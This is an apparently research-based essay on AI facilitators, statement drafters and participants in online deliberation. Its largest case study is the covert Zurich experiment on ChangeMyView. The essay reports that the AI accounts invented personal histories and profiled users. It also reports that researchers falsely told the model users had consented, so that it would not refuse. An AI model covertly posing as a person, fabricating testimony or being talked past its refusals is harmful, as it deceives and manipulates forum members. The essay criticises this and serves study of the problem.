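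Income, education and attitudes to technology in general made no clear difference to people's interest in joining. A forum could therefore check that its members were balanced by age, income and education and still miss that it had lost the people who distrust AI. If the forum were discussing how to regulate AI, it would be missing much of one side of the argument.

Respondents especially disliked AI that summarised, organised or highlighted arguments, or that combined people's opinions, although researchers tend to consider these its most promising uses. They objected less to AI that checked facts. Models do make factual mistakes, but people can correct these with a source, whereas it is hard to prove that a summary has played down your point. The charity studies suggest that the public's caution about summaries is reasonable.

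The survey was hypothetical, and attitudes may have changed since early 2025 as more people have used AI. Experience with an AI facilitator seems to make people more accepting of it. In the study of heated conversations, people rated the same message as less warm and less competent when it was labeled as AI, but those who had been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it. Participants in the charity studies also liked their facilitator. But people who stay away because of the AI never get that experience, so satisfaction surveys of participants will overstate the facilitator's popularity.

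*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, may provide more evidence about trust. In spring 2026 they ran a randomised experiment in Finland in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. AI helped some of them learn about the subject or bring different viewpoints together. But because the students had all signed up for an experiment, the results can't show who would have declined an ordinary invitation.

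### From small groups to open forums

An open forum lacks most of the conditions that made facilitation manageable in these trials. The groups had three or four members, who were all present at once and knew when the discussion would end. Most were strangers to each other, and they were paid to take part, which gave them a reason to read the facilitator's messages and stay to the end. A Reddit thread may have hundreds of participants in dozens of branches. Some read it hours after the argument has finished, and anyone who finds the facilitator annoying can leave.

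Several techniques stop working under these conditions. It is obvious who hasn't spoken in a group of three, but the silent members of an open thread are thousands of readers whom the software may not be able to identify, and messages urging them to comment would be spam. A rule that responds to 20 seconds of silence makes no sense when replies take hours. An open thread also usually has no agenda to keep to and no list of checked arguments from which to pick a neglected one.

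Long messages are also a bigger problem in a busy thread. One 79-word message is tolerable in a small chat, but repeating it in every branch would bury the comments it is meant to encourage. Members could also exploit a facilitator that summarises. In the charity studies, the AI gave weight to unusual proposals even though nobody was trying to make it do so. A group that posted the same fringe demand in several branches might get it into every summary as one of the main positions.

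Other techniques could carry over, such as asking for a reason or pointing out an unanswered question, because they need only a few comments as context. RegulationRoom's facilitators did this in written discussions that people could join or leave at any time, so the site is closer to a forum than a five-minute chat is. But its facilitators were human, and its participants had come to comment on a particular regulation.

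The hiring and charity trials also measured only a single short session. If an AI always asks for the missing reason, members may come to rely on it instead of asking each other. Epstein and Leshed similarly feared that focusing on the immediate consultation would neglect people's skills, and Córdova and colleagues raise the same concern about groups that get used to being organised. On a forum where people argue for years, this reliance could matter more than any improvement in one thread.

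A forum could test whether its AI's messages help, with little effort, by borrowing a feature of the Stanford platform, which leaves out some of its prompts at random so that its developers can estimate whether the prompts work. Each time the AI was about to post, the software would decide at random whether to post the message or withhold it. Moderators could then compare otherwise similar conversations with and without the message to see whether opponents answered each other's points, whether new people joined in, and whether one side's views gained ground. They should also choose at random which threads have the AI at all, because some members will leave as soon as they see that an AI is present, and randomising individual messages can't detect that.

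## AI that writes a common statement from opposing views

When a council consults its residents, it usually reads a summary of their comments, so whoever writes the summary decides which objections the council hears about. People had this power long before AI did. Schritt (2025) argues in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy* that mini-publics, the small groups of citizens that organisers convene to deliberate on policy, often work as "consensus machines" that turn disagreement into something the authorities can manage.

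Suppose ten villagers discuss a 20 mph speed limit. Seven favour it because children walk to school along the main road. Three oppose it, all for the same reason: volunteer firefighters drive their own cars to the station when an alarm comes in, and a lower limit would delay the fire engine. An AI could draft any of these summaries, which the villagers then rate from 1 to 7:

| Summary | Wording | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
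|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | "Residents want a 20 mph limit to protect children." | 7 | 1 |
| Vague | "Residents want safe roads, and any change should consider everyone's needs." | 5 | 5 |
| Full | "All ten want safe roads. Seven support a 20 mph limit. Three oppose it because it would delay volunteer firefighters." | 6 | 4 |

Which summary wins depends on how the software counts people's preferences. In head-to-head votes, the majority summary beats each of the others by seven to three. The full summary has the highest average rating, 5.4 against 5.2 and 5.0. A rule that picks the summary with the highest minimum rating chooses the vague one, because nobody rates it below 5. A bridging rating, which would weigh the two sides equally here, would score the vague and full summaries the same. But only the full summary includes the advice that the council should talk to the fire service before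 it buys any signs.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known system of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It deals with each person privately, as some human mediators do. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

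1. Each person takes five minutes to write an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model, the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements for the group.
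5. The people rank these statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and the people rank those too.
7. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The reward model learned from people's rankings of earlier statements. It gives each statement a score *r* for each person, and the chance that the person prefers statement A to statement B is

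p = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. This specially trained model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2024 that was given only a prompt. Current models might do as well as the trained model with only a prompt.

The system counts votes by comparing statements in pairs, and a statement that beats all the others wins. This stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model often writes several versions of the same thing. But it would also pick the majority summary in the village, so the three opponents would have to rely on the critiques, or on neighbours who prefer a statement that includes them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay from the same line of work, points out that designers could choose a counting rule that gives minorities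 more weight.

### Preference, division and the weight of the minority

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. That is a modest lead over amateurs. The online explainer *Habermas Machine* notes that the mediators came from the same pool as the other participants. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

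In three sets of groups, people chose the statement revised using their critiques over the original 64–68% of the time. They could have been favoring whichever statement came last, so the researchers had 50 more groups compare revisions from a version of the AI that received their critiques with revisions from one that didn't. The groups ranked the revisions based on their critiques higher.

The groups also ended up less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by up to 40, so the rise equals roughly one switch in every five groups. Agreement didn't change among 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. It rose about as much when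 a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, which suggests that the procedure matters more than who drafts the statement.

However, people can move closer together without reconsidering anything. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed two online deliberations spanning 32 countries and measured whether people kept the same order on each question, from most opposed to most in favour. The order stays the same if everyone edges towards the middle, but changes if people reconsider for their own reasons. Deliberation changed the order more than answering the surveys alone did on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other, and on some issues it drove people further apart. Applying this measure to the Habermas Machine's groups would help show whether people had reconsidered or merely drifted towards the group.

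#### How much the minority counted

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. Software converted every text into numbers and placed it on a line between a plain "no" and a plain "yes" to the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29. In the statements revised after the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Apparently the minority objects to a first draft that leans towards the majority, and the revision moves towards the minority.

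This is good evidence that the system doesn't just favor the majority, but the measure captures only a statement's position, not its reasons. The vague village summary takes no side, so it would fall near the middle of the line and give the minority a weight of about 0.5, more than their share, even though it doesn't mention the fire engine. People's opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

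An AI drafter can also add ideas of its own. In a session on compulsory voting that the explainer reproduces, the winning first statement proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. Four of the five participants ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part before the revision. A new compromise can help a stuck group, but a reader of the final statement might assume a citizen had thought of it.

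The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no link between the lean of the AI's statements and the direction groups moved, so they argue that bias in the model did not cause the shifts. The test could have missed a small effect, though, and in the charity studies by Parisi and colleagues, an AI changed where the money went without anyone intending it.

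### Objections and replies

Critics worry that an AI designed to win endorsement will write statements too vague to oppose. The evidence from small groups is against this, since outside raters found the AI's statements more informative than the human ones. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* concedes that the same method might produce short, bland statements in very large groups. It proposes working in stages: 1,000 residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would draft a statement for each table, then merge the statements ten at a time. Anyone could inspect the intermediate statements and see where an objection disappeared. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) offers some support for this approach. It found that summarizing in stages reduced how much a speaker's position in the debate affected whether the summary included them. However,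 an objection raised at only two tables could still be lost in the two rounds of merging.

Tessler and colleagues respond to the concern about lost dissent by arguing that a group statement need not express a single view, since people may endorse it as a fair record of what they still disagree about. The full village summary is an example. But the system is designed to produce statements that members rank highly, whatever their reasons, so it will record a disagreement only if enough members prefer statements that record it.

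The most fundamental objection is that the participants never talk to each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against what he valued.

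Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation loses nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships, but argue that it reduces social pressure and stops a few people from dominating. Both points seem right, and their experiments can't settle which matters more. The groups that read each other's opinions without a mediator couldn't reply to them, so the experiments don't show that an AI's statement does more than ten minutes of ordinary argument would.

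Some newer systems remove people further from the exchange. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and coming back to a discussion takes time that most people don't have. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates lawmakers with AI agents and has a mediator draft statements over five rounds. The agents have no direct contact with each other, and their original positions stay fixed. Such simulations can show how a drafting method behaves, but not whether real opponents would accept the result.

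### Drafting between rounds of discussion

Dynamic Deliberation keeps people in the discussion and, after each round, has the AI write consensus statements for them to vote on. Enríquez, Pentland and colleagues developed it to get more thoughtful public discussion than town halls and comment threads usually produce. The AI also proposes focal points for the next round, which are specific questions that could refine or extend any emerging agreement. In the village, where all ten want safe roads near the school, a focal point might be whether the limit could apply only at the start and end of the school day.

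The working paper *Beyond Moderation* reports that people had more nuanced conversations with this help and preferred both the conversations and the outcomes. The effects were strongest among people whose initial views were the most extreme. This is encouraging, because those people have the most reason to reject any likely compromise. But they also have the most room to shift, so a larger effect among them doesn't necessarily mean that the AI handles strong disagreement especially well.

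It is also unclear which part of the method helps. The discussions without AI continued with the original prompt, so some of the benefit may come from getting any new question. Researchers could test this by giving another set of groups new questions that a person wrote in advance.

The method later became part of a platform built for Washington, DC, whose government wanted to know what residents thought about technology. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), participants first consider the topic alone, then answer an AI's questions, see how opinion is distributed, and discuss. Showing the distribution is a sensible safeguard, because participants can compare it with the AI's consensus statement. The AI still has a good deal of influence because it chooses what the discussion focuses on. If it always builds on emerging agreement,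 the group may never discuss the points on which it disagrees.

### Summaries of thousands of comments

Polis, an online consultation tool, avoids much of the drafting problem by keeping people's own words. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Software then groups people who vote alike and highlights which statements are popular across groups and which divide them. *Habermolt* contrasts this map of disagreement with a single consensus statement. But participants in an experiment described by the Toda Peace Institute found the final report hard to understand. Since nobody votes on everything, the software also has to estimate what people think from incomplete votes. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that Polis shows higher-ranked statements more often, so a statement that ranks low early on gets fewer chances to recover.

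Language models can turn thousands of comments or votes into a readable report, but they tend to represent unusual opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models. On two questions with 1,000 opinions each, the summaries represented people less well if they thought they were in the minority. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs, and about 0.02 for one about how AI had changed people's lives. Opinions that were unusual in content also scored 0.03–0.04 lower on average, while randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap. These differences are small, and the scores come from a trained model whose ratings match those of human judges only moderately well. But the differences appeared in nearly every comparison, and even a small disadvantage adds up if it recurs in every consultation.

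#### An audit of Canada's consultation

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined the Canadian government's public consultation on its AI strategy, which received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Several language models sorted the responses, people reviewed the work at several stages, and officials used the results to draft a report. Mahajan compared the report's six-sentence summaries on two topics with what about 2,500 and 2,750 people had written.

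He converted each response and each summary sentence into numbers, then gave every person a coverage score based on the similarity between their response and the closest summary sentence. For comparison, he used six randomly chosen responses as a makeshift summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The official summaries covered people 9.1% and 8.0% worse than the random ones.

Coverage also varied widely between groups. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. By that measure, 88% of a group of 193 people who distrusted technology and its oversight were excluded, compared with none of a group of 503 who wrote about building public trust in AI. One summary presented the case for workforce skills and left out the opposing criticism of technology in schools.

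Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The audit found that 16.9% and 15.3% of people were excluded, but about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far below the average, so these totals mostly reflect how exclusion was defined. The random summaries also consist of participants' own words, which probably makes them more similar to what other participants wrote. And the measure can count a view as omitted when the summary describes it in general terms. The summary on trust mentioned strong scepticism, yet most of the distrustful group counted as excluded. Mahajan accepts this problem and treats a low score as a reason to investigate.

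The uneven coverage is harder to dismiss, because the ranking of the groups stayed the same when he moved the threshold. Dissent alone doesn't explain it, since a group sceptical of AI in education was almost fully covered, while half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation was excluded. The audit also can't show that AI caused the gaps, because officials who read every response themselves might have left out the same people.

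### Checking whether every group is represented

An audit also needs a standard for how much space a minority deserves. Researchers often use justified representation, an idea from voting theory. If *n* people share *k* places, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar preferences should get at least one place that represents them.

Each sentence of the village's summary could count as a place. With three sentences, a group needs 10/3, or about 3.3, people to qualify for a place, so the three opponents are too few. With four sentences, a group needs only 2.5 people, so they qualify. The summary's length therefore helps determine whose objection qualifies, and organisers should fix it before they know what the objections are.

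De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, applied this standard to the questions that participants in deliberative polls put to experts. Participants may propose hundreds of questions for about ten places. The researchers find the largest group of participants who would all prefer the same omitted question to every question on the list, then divide the group's size by *n*/*k*. The list meets the standard if the result is below 1.

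The lists that human moderators chose failed in six of twelve panels. In the worst case, there were 293 questions for 11 places, so a group of about 27 was entitled to one, but a group of about 60 had none. A typical list written by GPT-4o did better than the moderators' list in ten panels but still failed in three. The best of 100 such lists passed in every panel, as did the best combination of participants' own questions, which a program picked.

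So a good list doesn't require an AI to write anything, and people may trust a list more if they recognise their own questions in it. The comparison is biased towards the software, because the researchers selected its best lists by the same score they used to judge them. They also inferred people's preferences from how similar the wording was. "Why would a lower limit save lives?" and "Why would a lower limit cost lives?" have similar wording, but the people asking them want different answers.

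Justified representation also sets only a minimum. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) explains that one selected opinion may represent far more people than another, and that a stricter version requires each to represent about the same number. Even under the stricter version, the selected opinions can include near-duplicates.

A forum could apply the same standard to the comments it puts at the top of a thread. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tested this on comments about campus protests from Remesh, another platform for collecting opinions. Requiring justified representation made the top comments much more representative without lowering other measures of conversational quality. This suggests that a forum can favour civil comments and still represent each large group.

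Organisers could also ask the people described in a written summary to check it. Before the village's statement goes to the council, each side could correct the sentence about its own position, but not the one about the other side's. In a large consultation, a random sample from each group could do this, along with people whose responses the software found hard to place in any group.

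## AI accounts that take part in the argument

An AI participant brings its own arguments, unlike an AI drafter, which works from opinions people give it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran about 34 AI accounts on ChangeMyView without telling the members, the moderators or Reddit.

### How the Zurich accounts worked

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in a short draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Their software handled each new post in these steps:

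1. A language model checked whether the post needed knowledge of events after 2023. If it did, the software skipped it.
2. The software randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions: generic, personalised or community-aligned.
3. In the personalised condition, a model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
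4. One or more models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

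That review let through many invented personal histories. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers' instructions ruled out lying about facts and real events but allowed the models to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". One account wrote as a man who had suffered statutory rape at 15. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In an argument about immigration, an account invented a Hispanic wife whose family had come from El Salvador.

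In the prompt for guessing people's traits, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about privacy, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows. Presumably they did this to stop the model from refusing.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. Accounts adopted an identity, such as a profession or a nationality, in 43% of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Only 4% of the comments claimed formal credentials, which readers might have asked to see.

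Jaidka and Ahmed's other figures should be read with more care. They found disagreement in 93% of the comments and treat this as a sign of unusually adversarial AI, but ChangeMyView requires top-level replies to challenge the poster. Their human comparison comments come from earlier studies, not from the same threads. A language model did the labelling, although people checked samples of its work.

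### What the delta rates show

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They discarded those that someone later deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI appeared three to six times as persuasive as the members, but the researchers randomised posts only among the three AI conditions. The human baseline is the success rate of other people's top-level comments, including hasty ones and those by first-time commenters.

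The draft partly answers this objection by comparing the AI with experienced members, who had each already won at least 30 deltas and had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The AI's generic replies did better than about 96% of these members. The researchers report that replying early did not explain the result. However, the AI skipped posts about recent events, and the draft mentions no such filter for the experienced members.

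The deleted posts are a bigger problem because they make up 55% of the total. ChangeMyView expects posters to answer challengers within three hours, and a poster who never comes back is unlikely to award a delta. If the AI had earned no deltas on the deleted posts, its overall success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. The comparison is fairer than it looks if the researchers also dropped deleted posts from the baseline, but they don't say in the draft whether they did.

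The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals that allow a rough check: 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. Those comments may include follow-up replies, so this isn't a reliable success rate either. It still suggests that the AI did better than the average human comment, though perhaps by a factor of three rather than six.

Each AI reply was also the best of 16 drafts, while most people post their first. This is an unfair test of writing ability, since people would also do better if someone picked the best of their 16 attempts. But it is a reasonable test of what a forum might face, because extra drafts cost an operator very little.

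A more serious objection, from Willison, is that the models could invent experiences and honest members couldn't, so the experiment may have compared fabricators with truthful people rather than AI with humans. A fourth condition that banned invented personas would have tested this. The released comments can't resolve the question because they don't show which condition each came from.

Separate evidence suggests that AI can persuade without a false biography. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for the same policies in live text chats. The AI, whose strategy was to provide information, moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though they had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and stood to win cash prizes. So the direction of the Zurich result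 is believable, even if its size isn't.

A delta also reveals little about lasting change, and the researchers did not contact posters later to ask what they still believed.

The comparison between the AI conditions is on firmer ground, because chance decided which posts went where. Profiling people raised the delta rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. The most intrusive part of the experiment therefore had no detectable benefit. (The deletions weaken even this comparison a little, since a poster may delete a post because of the replies it gets.)

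### The complaint and what followed

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told members on 26 April in an announcement, *META* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. They explained that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. They asked the university to issue a public apology, conduct an internal review, oppose publication, and require researchers to get moderators' consent before interacting with users.

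One of the moderators' complaints was that the researchers got approval from the ethics commission for arguments based on values, then switched to personalised ones without going back to it.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, that they had checked each comment, and that people on ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views. They apologised for breaking the rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

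The university at first took a similar position. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, but it called the risks minimal and thought it would be disproportionate to suppress the results. It later emerged that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers followed neither recommendation.

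Reddit reacted more strongly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised more fully, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data. Copies of the draft had already circulated, so the headline figures became widely known.

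The researchers had a point that a laboratory study can't show how AI performs among people who don't know they are being studied. But they had other options. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView threads. Oswald and colleagues created private subreddits for people who had agreed to take part. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* suggested asking members in advance whether they would accept some deception for research. Most would probably have refused, as the commenter conceded, but that is a poor reason not to ask them.

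The university and the moderators were also concerned with different harms. The university assessed risks to individuals, such as trauma, while the moderators argued that "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." Gilbert, who studied r/AskHistorians, made the same case to other researchers. She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Nobody has measured how much trust ChangeMyView lost, but the concern is reasonable for a forum that depends on strangers taking one another's arguments seriously.

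### What covert accounts damage

Some readers saw little harm, including a commenter on Retraction Watch's report who argued that any effect comes from the words, whoever wrote them, and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. This is largely true of arguments that readers can check for themselves. For example, the question of who would decide what counts as reckless driving is equally good whether a lawyer, a teenager or a language model wrote it.

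Personal testimony is useful to readers only if it is true. Suppose a thread is discussing whether patients should travel abroad for cheaper surgery, and a member describes being left without pain relief in a foreign hospital. Readers can't check the story, and it tells them nothing if a model made it up. One of the Zurich accounts did claim to have received poor care in a foreign hospital. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the invented testimony was manipulation even when the conclusion it supported was sound. It also hurts people with real experiences, because readers who have been fooled before may doubt them.

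Covert AI also makes a member's response to a warning a poor test of good faith, because a language model can accept every correction graciously and still pursue the goal its operator set. The forum intends members to be able to change each other's minds, but a member who spends an evening answering such an account won't change its goal, although the replies may persuade other readers.

AI accounts also make reputation less reliable. A high delta count normally shows that someone has argued well for a long time. The Zurich accounts together earned more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's score for upvotes, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. An operator with dozens of accounts could keep the ones that become popular and abandon the rest, which would make the remaining accounts look more trustworthy than they are.

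A long, careful reply used to be evidence that someone cared enough to write it. In the chats that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Forums set no such limits, so people can spend an hour on a reply. That should help them, but unlike an AI, few people have time to do this in every thread.

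### Whether a label is enough

Labelling AI comments would deal with the false testimony, since few readers would believe a survivor's story under an AI label. Labels may do less to limit persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

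Almost everyone in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI even without the label, so the label gave them no new information. It would on a forum, where members assume they are talking to people. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which AI dialogues were about as persuasive whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI. A forum that allows AI participants should therefore show members both that a participant is an AI and what its operator has told it to achieve. This depends on operators telling the truth and on rules that let someone check.

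Hiding the aim does not guarantee success, either. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. ChangeMyView is an exception, because its posters ask for arguments. An account there can argue openly and forcefully while hiding that it is an AI.

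#### A bot that adds missing arguments

An AI participant can introduce arguments nobody has mentioned, rather than try to win. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) built one that does this in *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*. They first asked 66 experts for arguments about using AI in healthcare and compiled a list. Groups of four or five people then discussed the question by text for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list and posted one missing argument, beginning "Have you considered".

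In one group, members were discussing how AI could analyse patients' charts when the bot suggested that AI might spot rare symptoms. A member agreed and added that it could draw on much larger databases. In another group, the bot raised the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems, and the next person ignored the bot and answered someone else.

The researchers ran two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. The second one tested the AI label:

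| How the bot appeared | Distinct arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |
| Moderator | 17.4 |

Labelling the bot as AI made no statistically significant difference to the range of arguments. Its role mattered more. Whether or not it was labelled as AI, the bot had a clear effect on how many arguments each person made when it was a moderator, but not when it was a participant. People may take a suggestion from whoever runs the discussion more seriously than one from another member. This is a reason for forums to give such a bot an official, visible role rather than an ordinary account.

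The gain is also smaller than it sounds. The researchers didn't count the bot's own messages, but they did count its suggestions when a member repeated them. The bot offered three new arguments per discussion, and groups with a bot made one or two more arguments than groups without one, so the extra arguments may have been the bot's suggestions. Those suggestions are still useful if the group would otherwise have missed them, but the result doesn't show that the bot prompted people to think of more arguments themselves.

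Members did not participate more equally. In the second experiment, most groups with a bot also felt that the discussion represented people's views less well. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the interruptions distracted people from an already short conversation, and that a list of mainstream arguments may have left people with fringe views feeling ignored. Healthcare AI is a fairly calm subject, whereas in a thread about abortion, members would probably fight over what belonged on the list, and the bot would appear biased toward the side with more missing arguments.

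### Comparing AI influence with deliberation

Even an honest, labelled AI can change what people think, so a forum needs a way to judge whether that influence is acceptable. But people who disagree about tax will also disagree about whether an AI that makes users favour higher taxes is doing harm. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, try to avoid this problem by asking people to agree on a fair process instead of a correct answer.

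The benchmark compares chatbots with deliberative polls, the format Stanford built its platform for. If opinion shifts after balanced briefing and discussion, people at least had a respectable reason to change their minds. Suppose average support for a new nuclear plant rises from 5.0 to 5.6 out of 10 in such a poll. A chatbot that raised support among its users would be moving opinion in the same direction as informed discussion did, while a drop in support would need explaining. A result on one proposal is weak evidence, so the benchmark looks for a pattern across many.

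Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, covering taxes and benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of AI chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 people in the United States to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the topics with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The travel group showed no such pattern, so using a chatbot alone didn't cause it. The six models had similar effects, even though people rated some much more enjoyable and accurate than others.

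The AI conversations matched the polls only in the direction that average opinion moved. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but it hardly changed after the AI conversations. The researchers suspect that the models agreed with users more than a political opponent would, though they didn't test this. The difference matters for contentious deliberation because average opinion can move in the expected direction while the two sides stay as far apart as before.

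The main objection is that opinion can move in the same direction for different reasons. If people in a poll come to support the nuclear plant after questioning engineers about waste, a chatbot could produce the same rise in support by inventing an engineer, and the benchmark would score both alike. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and warn developers not to train models to score well on it. They also accept that a model might score worse because it gave people accurate information that the poll's briefing material left out, and so changed their opinions differently.

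The benchmark is therefore most useful for flagging possible problems. A large divergence, especially one that benefits the company behind the model, would be a good reason to read the conversations, but a good score can't replace reading them. The results also come from models acting as discussion partners in private chats, and a model instructed to win deltas might behave quite differently. A forum would need to test its own bot with the prompt it uses.

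### Rules and detection

ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI content and bots, while r/AskHistorians tries to keep out all AI-written text. A disclosure rule lets someone who writes in a second language improve a draft with AI and say so, whereas a complete ban would either exclude that person or encourage them to hide it. But a disclosure rule does little against an operator who intends to lie. A forum could also forbid invented personal experience, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This would target the worst of what the Zurich accounts did without penalising people who use AI to fix their grammar.

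All of these rules are hard to enforce. The Zurich draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and presents this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend in. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChangeMyView's Rule 3 forbids accusing other members of arguing in bad faith. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that members could discuss the fake accounts without breaking the rule. In January 2025, members who suspected a bot were supposed to report it privately, where the researchers wouldn't have seen it. Still, the moderators evidently didn't uncover the experiment themselves, and Jaidka and Ahmed cite several studies in which people struggled to tell AI text from human text.

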